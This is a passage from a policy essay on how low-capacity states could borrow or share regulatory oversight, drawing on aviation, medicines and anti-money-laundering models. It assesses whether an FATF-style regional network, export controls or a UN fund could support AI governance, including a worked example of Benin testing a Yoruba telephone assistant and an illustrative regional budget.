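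ICAO has since had to send help to the shared regulator. ICAO's *Strengthening of the ECCAA and the safety and security oversight systems* describes a programme to improve the authority's organisation, funding and powers, partly to recover its Category 1 rating from the FAA. Pooling reduces the number of experts a region needs, but somebody still has to find, train and pay them.

### Visiting inspectors in the Pacific

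Ten Pacific states share inspectors through the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) without handing over the final decision. According to ICAO, the members of PASO's treaty include Niue, Tuvalu and Papua New Guinea. Niue takes part although it is not an ICAO member.

A government first gives PASO's inspectors legal authority to inspect. PASO then sends an inspector, who works with local officials to examine the airline or airport and reports any faults to the national authority. That authority decides whether to issue, renew or suspend the licence, and must make sure that the operator complies.

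The scheme is small. PASO recorded 519 audit workdays in 2019, according to Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services*. That is about what two full-time inspectors work in a year, or 52 days per member if divided equally. The scheme also depends on travel, and in 2022 PASO was still planning its return to in-country visits after the pandemic.

ICAO studied the Pacific islands' needs in 2019. In its 2026 roadmap, presented to the region's governments, it still aims to strengthen PASO so that it can provide level 2 services. This division of labour has a weak point, because a PASO inspector can find a dangerous fault and then leave a small national office to confront the only airline that serves the island.

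### Borrowing a medicine's approval

Medicines regulators often use one another's work. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators on four levels of maturity. A regulator at level 3 is stable, works well and has enough staff. In December 2023 only five African regulators, those of Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania, had reached that level, according to Mail & Guardian's *How to get meds to Africa faster — and safer* (2023).

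A regulator at a lower level can still make a sound decision by relying on a better-equipped one. IMDRF (2024), a forum of medical device regulators, defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment while reaching one's own decision. Under the WHO's shared-assessment procedure, it works roughly like this:

1. A company whose medicine already has a trusted authority's approval applies to sell it in a smaller country.
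2. The smaller country's regulator promises to keep the technical file confidential, and receives the assessment and inspection reports.
3. It checks that the product on offer is the same one, and considers whether anything about local patients or conditions changes the conclusion.
4. It decides for itself whether to register the medicine.
5. It watches what happens once people start taking the medicine.

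WHO (2018) stresses that the smaller regulator chooses which medicines to treat this way and retains sovereign authority over each decision. Regulators that cannot get the confidential reports can still learn a lot from published summaries.

States cannot borrow all their oversight from abroad. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists monitoring for harm, market surveillance, and oversight of local manufacturing and distribution as tasks for national authorities. A European laboratory may establish that a tablet is safe, but it will not notice counterfeit copies in a market in Cotonou. Relying on foreign assessments should free staff for these local tasks.

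A similar procedure for diagnostic tests is quick but not widely used. According to WHO, 41 national regulators had signed up by late 2025, but countries had registered only 38 products through it, in 71 days on average.

APACMed (2026), an association of medical technology companies in the Asia-Pacific, warns against measuring reliance by the number of agreements instead of the time it saves. It also found that governments worried reliance would weaken their authority to decide, although the procedures leave that authority with them. The association's members profit from quicker approvals, so they have a reason to play down this worry, but the warning about measurement seems fair.

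### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union set up the African Medicines Agency so that countries could draw on one shared review. By December 2023, companies had submitted over 30 applications for its pilot through a digital platform that South Africa's regulator provided. The agency reviews a medicine or a factory, but national authorities still decide whether to grant marketing authorisation (African Medicines Agency, 2026).

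Progress has been slow. Rwanda was the first country to ratify the agency's treaty, in 2019, but the agency did not start work until October 2025 and inaugurated its seven technical committees a year later. By then 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, up from 27 in December 2023.

The agency needs members with expertise to lend, but some of the countries with the most to contribute were slow to ratify its treaty. South Africa had not ratified when it was providing the pilot's filing system, so it had no vote on the agency's leadership. Nigeria, another of the five strongest regulators in 2023, deposited its ratification only in October 2026, according to Nigerian Tribune's *NAFDAC DG canvasses coordinated regulation of medicine in Africa* (2026).

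Strong regulators have found it easier to co-operate with one another. In February 2025 seven of Africa's level 3 authorities, including Nigeria's and South Africa's, agreed to share assessment and inspection reports, according to Africa CDC's *Landmark Agreement Among Africa's Leading National Medicines Regulatory Authorities to Foster Collaboration* (2025). This saves the seven work, but the agreement does not include countries with almost no regulator. The international network of AI safety institutes has the same limitation.

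### Paying for national capacity

Instead of lending a state oversight, funders can pay it to build its own. The UN has suggested the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model for AI. The fund has disbursed more than US$65 billion since 2002. A national committee designs a programme, independent experts review the proposal, and the fund pays in instalments as the country meets agreed targets. Inspectors check how the country spent the money.

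Even this fund struggles to raise what it needs. It sought US$18 billion in its latest round and raised US$12.64 billion, about 70%, according to UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027*. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, describes the US$5.36 billion gap as unprecedented. Under the 2027–2029 grants, 35 countries should start paying for 61 parts of their programmes themselves.

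Oversight is hard to fund with temporary grants because a regulator must pay salaries every year and, as with financial-crime assistance, trained staff may leave. A donor could reduce the risk by paying a falling share of salaries over ten years, but few donors commit for that long.

### What exists for AI

AI has plenty of statements about capacity and few working arrangements for sharing oversight:

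| Scheme | Running by late 2026 | Still a promise |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | A continental AI strategy, adopted in 2024 | A US$60 billion fund for AI in Africa, announced in 2025 by a separate summit |
| ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations | Voluntary guidance from 2024, extended to generative AI in 2025 | Any shared power to inspect or enforce |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A first session and a published summary | Common understandings, at the second session in May 2027 |
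| UN Global Fund for AI | A financing proposal | US$1–3 billion |
| UNESCO and UN Development Programme | Readiness assessments and advice | Help with carrying out the recommendations |
| International network of institutes | Shared methods and published guidance | Test results for governments outside the network |

The African Union's strategy calls for its members to write national strategies and build institutions, but it does not create a continental AI regulator. ASEAN's guides are addressed mainly to organisations that develop or use AI. A ministry can use them when writing a contract, but they are not legally binding. Timor-Leste joined ASEAN in October 2025, so it now has regional guidance, but nobody in the region has the power to enforce it.

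The money for Africa is uncertain. The Global AI Summit on Africa announced the US$60 billion fund in early 2025. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres warned that several recent announcements, including this one, among the largest, had not clearly identified where the money would come from. He also calculated that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere could still miss out.

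### The UN's forum and its proposed fund

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with every government on an equal footing. Organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Many of those governments probably want computers and trained programmers more than they want inspectors.

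The co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one of its four areas of agreement was that countries need capacity as well as access. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* says the co-chairs count the capacity to govern AI as part of this. The Dialogue has a broad mandate for discussion but cannot inspect anything. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives it legitimacy but also makes real agreement harder.

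Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI and head of an AI institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety auditing and standard-setting, according to 王 and 陈's (2026) report for China's state news agency, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. He said that AI agents were widening the gap and recommended open-source models, which countries can adapt to local needs. This advice is sensible for a government that wants its own tools, though open models are harder to police.

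The UN's practical help is scattered across its agencies. On the second day of the Geneva meeting, the UN launched an AI Resource Hub to bring their tools together. G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026) reports that 508 are in use. A small ministry may need help just to choose among them.

The fund is the most ambitious part of the UN's plans. Guterres sorted countries into five tiers by their AI capacity. Countries at tier 0 have unreliable internet connections, little expertise and usually no national strategy. Those at tier 1 have a small group of AI professionals, some basic computing and a few pilot projects. With US$1–3 billion, the fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

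The AI fund would provide about US$11–33 million per country if it were spread over all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable. By comparison, the IMF spent an average of US$95,000 per country on financial-crime assistance in its latest year. But most of the AI fund would probably go to computing, data, models and skills. Guterres lists informed lawmakers and regulators as one of five benefits and sets aside no fixed share for them.

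He offered several ways to raise the money, including a voluntary contribution by technology platforms of 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising US$1 billion a year this way would require US$2–10 trillion in such transactions. He cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over US$2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or about US$130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would take nearly eight years to reach the bottom of its range.

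In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at US$3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News). He also said that governments had responded to his call for a network on AI capacity-building (South Asian Herald, 2026). Yet in May two digital-policy organisations, CCG and GNI (2026), were still asking the UN to proceed with the fund and find ways to finance it. No large pledge seems to have followed.

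### Sharing test results

Safety institutes could help other governments more cheaply by sharing their test results. Anyone can use the network's published guidance, but no published agreement seems to oblige an institute to share its results with a government that has no institute.

Institutes have decent reasons to be cautious about sharing full test reports. A detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and developers may show an institute confidential material that they would not show 190 governments. Medicines regulators face much the same problem with company secrets. Institutes could copy their solution by publishing a summary of each test and, with the developer's consent, giving the full report to governments that promise to protect it.

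A harder problem is that AI safety institutes do not approve systems. When a small medicines regulator relies on a foreign one, it can examine the foreign regulator's decision and the reasons for it. An AI safety institute provides measurements, and a government has to decide for itself whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable in a chatbot for tourists or in a system that allocates hospital beds. The natural time to decide is when a ministry buys a system, because the ministry can refuse to sign the contract.

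### A model tested in English and used in Yoruba

Suppose Benin, where many people speak Yoruba, buys a telephone assistant for its health-insurance office. An institute in an English-speaking country has tested the underlying model in English. Benin can borrow some of the results:

| Question | Can Benin rely on the foreign test? |
|---|---|
| Can the model help someone write malicious code? | Mostly, since an attacker in Benin can also type in English |
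| Does it refuse harmful requests? | Partly, since safeguards may be weaker in Yoruba |
| Does it understand callers? | No |
| Does it give the right answers about Benin's insurance? | No |
| Does it treat private records properly? | Only in part, since this depends on how the office connects it to its files |

The gap on understanding callers can be huge. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). If those are error rates per word and the errors are independent, which is a simplification, then:

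chance of hearing a whole request correctly = (1 − error rate)^number of words

For a three-word request, the chance is at least 83% in English and at most about 6% in Yoruba. A very favorable report from the foreign institute would be accurate, but the insurance office would learn almost nothing from it about whether its callers can get help.

The office could test for this itself at modest cost. It could record 300 typical requests in the languages its callers use, run them through the assistant, and have two native speakers judge each answer. At five minutes an answer, the judging takes about 50 hours. If they find no serious errors, a standard rule of thumb gives the likely upper limit:

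highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The rule gives roughly 95% confidence if the test requests resemble real ones. In an office with 20,000 calls a month, even a 1% rate of seriously wrong answers could affect 200 people, so the office would still need a person people can call and a record of complaints. The WHO leaves this kind of monitoring to national authorities.

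Benin would also have to check that it was buying the model the institute had tested. Unlike an approved medicine, whose contents should stay the same from year to year, a cloud model can be changed by its developer overnight, and the vendor adds its own instructions and software. The contract should therefore name the version and require notice of changes, so that the office can repeat its 300 requests before accepting an update.

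Neighbours could share part of this work. Far more people speak Yoruba in Nigeria than in Benin, so a Nigerian agency could test how well the main systems understand the language, and Benin could rely on the results. Kenya, the network's only African member, could do the same for Swahili, which several of its neighbours also use. According to the United Nations, Guterres has mentioned shared regional centres among the options for building capacity. A centre that tested languages would be much cheaper than one that tried to test frontier models. Benin would still have to supply the questions about its own insurance rules and find someone who knew the answers.

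## Would the FATF's regional model work for AI?

The FATF's network puts pressure on governments by grading them and publishing the grades, and several researchers and former officials want something similar for AI. Parts of the model would probably work for rules on using and hosting AI systems. It fits rules on training frontier models less well, because nearly all of that training happens in a few countries. If neighbouring countries divided the work, Kenya could test speech software in Swahili for the others, but nothing would oblige them to use the results or do their share.

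### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed proposal comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, while national regulators dealt with the companies. Military and intelligence systems would fall outside the scheme, which has five parts:

1. Regulators in the leading AI countries agree on minimum standards and help other governments set up similar agencies.
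2. The organisation examines each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. It would probably rate a set of outcomes, as the FATF does.
3. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips or models to uncertified countries.
5. In a stronger version, a country must write these trade bans into its own law before the organisation will certify it.

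Governments are often slow to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather another government bore the cost. In the stronger version, the bans are already law, so a government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to change that law. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this design could also collapse if a large market left and others followed.

A certified country might have to license training runs above about 10^24 calculations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The data centres would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

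Under Trager and colleagues' plan for states with little capacity, the organisation would inspect companies at a government's request, and the government would keep the power to punish them. The organisation would also lend experts and help build a regulator. They cite the precedent of Kyrgyzstan, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site after an ICAO audit in 2016. Their board would include states without frontier developers, whereas Benin is not a member of the FATF. But their list of institutions has no regional bodies, so the help would have to come from one central staff.

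Trager and colleagues expect developing countries to be able to take part at low cost. That is probably right for licensing, since Timor-Leste has no frontier developer to license. The import ban would be much harder to enforce. A customs officer in Dili cannot tell whether a tractor's designers used a model from an uncertified country, and the manufacturer may not know either. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Small countries would probably have to copy a larger market's list of banned products.

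### Later proposals

Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, draws on her time as chair of the FATF's risk group. She thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. In her proposal, governments would agree on broad norms and turn them into criteria about real outcomes, and panels of experts from governments and companies would assess states and firms against them. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs. She wants a coalition on the scale of the G20 to run the system.

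Wagman does not discuss states that would fail for lack of staff, which is surprising given how much trouble such states have caused the FATF. Her panels would also include people from the industry under review, whereas the FATF relies on officials.

Other proposals borrow only part of the financial model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a suggestion by Heim and colleagues that governments could coordinate their oversight of computing power as FATF members do, without a formal treaty. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies the comparison to running trained models. It discusses the limits that providers set on each customer's use of a model, and compares using these limits for regulation to the FATF Recommendations in finance.

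Some rival plans are based on treaties or nuclear inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which the network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold, but most low-capacity states have no institute in that network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set standards, inspect developers and help countries with skills and computing infrastructure. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would copy the technical assistance of the WHO and the World Trade Organization, and pay for AI development through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Much of the help these plans offer poorer states would build their capacity to use AI rather than to regulate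 it.

The financial model that gained political support in 2026 was a domestic one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that polices American brokers under federal supervision. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing a version for AI in April. Google adopted the structure in June, and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also support the idea. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who thinks most technology vendors lack the capacity to regulate themselves. Such a body would have no reason to evaluate Benin, but it could still protect people there if it stopped an unsafe model before release.

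### The case for copying the FATF

The argument for a regional network rests on four premises:

1. Governments agree on a standard.
2. Officials from other countries can judge whether a government meets it.
3. A country that falls short loses something it values.
4. Regional bodies can find enough assessors.

If all four premises are true, a network could bring AI oversight to states that would not build it alone. But all four are more or less true of financial crime, and Benin's investigators still have few results despite good legal powers. A network for AI could probably get governments to pass laws and name a responsible office. Whether that office worked would depend on money and staff, which none of the four premises guarantees.

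### Is there a standard to apply?

The FATF began as a small group of mostly rich governments and wrote its first Recommendations within a year, and other countries signed up later. AI standards could develop the same way. AI executives have offered the G7 a common framework for setting standards, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, urged the G7 leaders to accept it, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

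The FATF's regional model would be difficult to apply to AI because the largest AI powers are diverging on how to govern it. According to Tech Policy Press, China and 28 other countries have founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the American approach consists of executive power and company blueprints, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". China and the United States both belong to the FATF, so a country like Laos has one standard on money laundering to meet. It could face two standards on AI, and China and the United States might each treat its choice as a sign of loyalty.

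AI standards may also go out of date before a weak state can meet them. U4 reports that a country on the grey list typically takes two to five years to fix its weaknesses and leave. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of 10^24 calculations would need regular adjustment as developers learned to do more with less computing. Wagman's preference for outcomes would help, because a requirement that an official can suspend a harmful system within a week would still make sense after several generations of models.

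There is no agreed standard for training frontier models, and there may not be one soon. A short standard on using AI has better prospects, because neither camp has much reason to object to a working address for receiving security warnings or a list of the AI systems that ministries use.

### Could officials from other countries judge compliance?

FATF assessors mostly examine laws, case files and staffing, and assessors of AI regulation could do the same. They would ask which office can stop an AI system, read that office's complaint records, and check when it last used its powers. An experienced auditor or data protection official could do this without knowing how to train a model.

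A score based only on documents would be less useful. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries in tiers from public documents. Its criteria for international participation include belonging to a specialist AI body, signing a joint statement, and having hosted an AI governance conference since 2024. A government could meet several of these without anyone who can answer a complaint. The scorecard also gives credit for cross-border investigations of foreign AI providers, which are much closer to what a regional evaluation would need to examine.

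Judging the oversight of frontier developers is harder. Trager and colleagues worry that international inspectors would learn technical secrets and spread them, so they propose that home governments oversee the most advanced companies. A foreign assessor would then judge the regulator without seeing much of the evidence it relied on. Documents from the developers would not make up for the missing evidence. *Beyond Training* found that three large providers offer tools that report how a model performed in tests, but none of them signs the results cryptographically, so an outsider has to trust that the report is honest and complete.

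Assessors also have to be willing to criticise powerful members. An article in Just Security, a US law and policy forum, calls on the FATF to state in its evaluation of the United States that the country is not keeping its commitments on non-profit organisations. The FATF can be somewhat lenient towards one large member and still be useful, because money laundering happens everywhere. In AI, a few governments oversee most frontier development, and a network that gave low ratings to small states such as Niue but excused those governments would miss the main risk.

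A jurisdiction with a large market could also grade other countries itself instead of relying on a network. The US Federal Aviation Administration already does this for aviation, and Trager and colleagues list a similar national programme as an option for AI. Such a programme would be quicker to set up than a network, but the countries it graded would have no say in it.

### What could a country lose?

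Capital inflows to grey-listed countries fall, partly because each bank is protecting itself, even though the FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on those countries or to cut off whole classes of customers. AI governance has several points of leverage, but none works as automatically.

| What a country could lose | Who can withhold it | Who would feel the loss | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
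| Bank payments and foreign investment | Thousands of banks and investors, each acting for itself | Nearly every country | Cash, crypto-assets, banks elsewhere |
| Specialised chips | A few governments, chiefly the United States | Countries that want large data centres | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad |
| Cloud services and the models that run on them | A few companies and their home governments | Businesses and ministries that use them | Open-weight models, or accounts registered abroad |
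| Markets for goods and services made with AI | Governments of large markets | Countries that export them | Selling elsewhere |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, once the files are public | Nobody | None needed |

Restricting chip exports is the most obvious way to apply pressure, because a few companies make the best chips and governments can block their export. But Niue does not want thousands of them, so a ban would not hurt it. Export controls also depend on American policy. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department was reportedly considering a rule that would tie export licences for AI chips to how much computing power the buyer wanted. It withdrew the proposal before issuing it, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, and launched a separate programme for American AI exports the same month. A government that wants to sell chips may hesitate to withhold them from a country with a weak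 regulator.

Cloud services reach far more countries, and companies could withhold them easily. *Beyond Training* found that all four large providers it studied can already limit where processing takes place. OpenAI also limits free access to a list of supported countries. But withholding services would mainly hurt students, clinics and small firms that had done nothing wrong. Anyone with bad intentions could switch to an open-weight model.

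For now, a finance minister would also fear losing AI services much less than a banking problem. If 10,000 people in Timor-Leste paid US$20 a month for AI services, they would spend US$2.4 million a year, less than 0.1% of the US$2.7 billion that commercial banks moved into and out of the country in 2024. Spending understates what the tools are worth to their users, and the loss would grow as ministries and businesses came to rely on them.

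The case for trade penalties is strongest for countries that sell software or office services to rich markets, because a government whose exporters could lose those customers would have good reason to seek certification. Trager and colleagues also cite a study of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. Few of the least developed countries export much AI work, so this pressure would mostly affect middle-income states.

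Offering states benefits may work better than taking benefits away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives states access to peaceful nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. An AI network could offer its members cheap computing, test results in their languages, and prompt warnings when a developer's system breaks into a government website. The paper also warns that the global South could end up with a verification system that it can use but cannot govern. Members of the FATF's regional bodies already have a similar complaint, since they must apply standards they cannot vote on.

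The network would do better, however, to send warnings to everyone and reserve the money and computing for members. If a non-member's hospital records were exposed, withholding a warning to punish its government would only harm patients.

### Banks in every country, developers in a few

If 190 jurisdictions applied the FATF standards perfectly and ten ignored them, launderers could still bring money into the financial system through a bank in any one of the ten and then move it elsewhere. The FATF therefore has good reason to want even small states like Niue and Tuvalu in the network.

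Training is different because so few companies can do it. Suppose 20 companies in the world could train a frontier model and 19 of them were in four countries. Good regulators in those four countries would cover 95% of the companies, and adding 150 countries with no developer would not raise that share. The number of countries with such companies could grow, since training a model of the same ability takes less computing each year, but governments could watch for that by tracking large purchases of chips.

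Regulators would also have to watch for companies that split a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues compare this with splitting a bank deposit into amounts too small to trigger a report. If the threshold were 10^24 calculations, a developer could divide a run of that size equally among five providers, and each would see only 2 × 10^23. Moving data between distant sites would slow the training, so splitting may be unattractive for the largest models. But if the five providers were in five countries, their governments would have to share information to notice it, much as financial intelligence units do through the Egmont Group.

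The comparison with banks does not hold when a company owns its machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that financial regulation works through intermediaries, while computing on a company's own premises involves none. A bank can report a suspicious customer, but no outside provider can report a developer that has its own data centre, so the host government would need to know about the data centre itself.

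The case for something like the FATF's universal coverage is therefore strongest for hosting. A government that lets anyone rent servers without questions can expose people in other countries to scams or untested models, so those countries have a legitimate reason to press it to change. The danger of havens for frontier developers is still mostly speculative. Many small states could meet a hosting standard with very little work, by declaring that they have no large data centre and promising to ask for help before they license one.

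Rules on the use of AI are urgent because faulty systems mostly harm people in the country that uses them, and every country needs someone who can deal with such cases. Other countries lose little if Benin fails to do this, so they have less justification for punishing it. An FATF-style public list would mostly add a penalty to the harm its people already suffer, so help with staff and testing makes more sense.

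### What a regional body would cost

Suppose 20 governments set up a regional body to evaluate one another's rules on using and hosting AI. It evaluates each member once every six years, as in the FATF's new round, which means about 3.3 evaluations a year. The other assumptions in the table are illustrative, and none comes from a real budget.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Rise in the total if the item doubles |
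|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 8 people at US$120,000 each, plus 20% for office costs | US$1,152,000 | 66% |
| Assessors' time | 4 assessors per evaluation, 40 days each, US$400 a day | US$213,000 | 12% |
| Travel | 6 people per evaluation, US$6,000 each | US$120,000 | 7% |
| Translation and editing | US$30,000 per evaluation | US$100,000 | 6% |
| Annual meeting and training | Fixed sum | US$150,000 | 9% |
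| Total | | US$1,735,000 | |

The budget depends most on the size of the secretariat. Doubling the number of evaluations would raise it by only 25% if the same staff ran them. But if five of the eight staff work on evaluations, the body would have to hire five more to keep their workload the same, and the budget would rise by about two-thirds. Pay also matters, because the budget would grow by half if the body had to offer four specialists US$300,000 each to compete with technology companies.

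Assessors cost less but may be harder to find. The body would need about 530 days of their time a year, roughly what PASO's aviation inspectors recorded for ten Pacific states in 2019. Over six years it would have to fill 80 assessor places, or four per member. Data protection officers, government auditors and bank supervisors could fill many of them, because the main task is to check whether an office does its job, but small governments also need those people at home. Few officials anywhere have run an AI regulator, and after nearly 30 years the APG still struggles to recruit assessors for a much older subject. It is therefore plausible but doubtful that the body could find enough assessors for use and hosting. It would not find enough for frontier training, because most people who understand that work have jobs at the companies under review.

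The budget comes to about US$87,000 a year per member. A government that pays its officials US$15,000 a year could hire nearly six people with that. In a country with nobody responsible for AI, even two of them would probably achieve more than an evaluation that confirmed the gap. Richer members would pay larger fees than poorer ones, but the network as a whole would still have to choose between spending on evaluations and spending on officials.

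A cheaper design would fully evaluate only the members with large data centres. If there were five of these, the other 15 would get a short review on paper, at US$10,000 each, and the secretariat would shrink to four people. The total would fall to about US$860,000 a year, mostly through lower salary costs. The US$875,000 saved would pay for 58 officials at US$15,000 each, or nearly three in every member country. Donors or richer members would have to commit to paying that amount every year.
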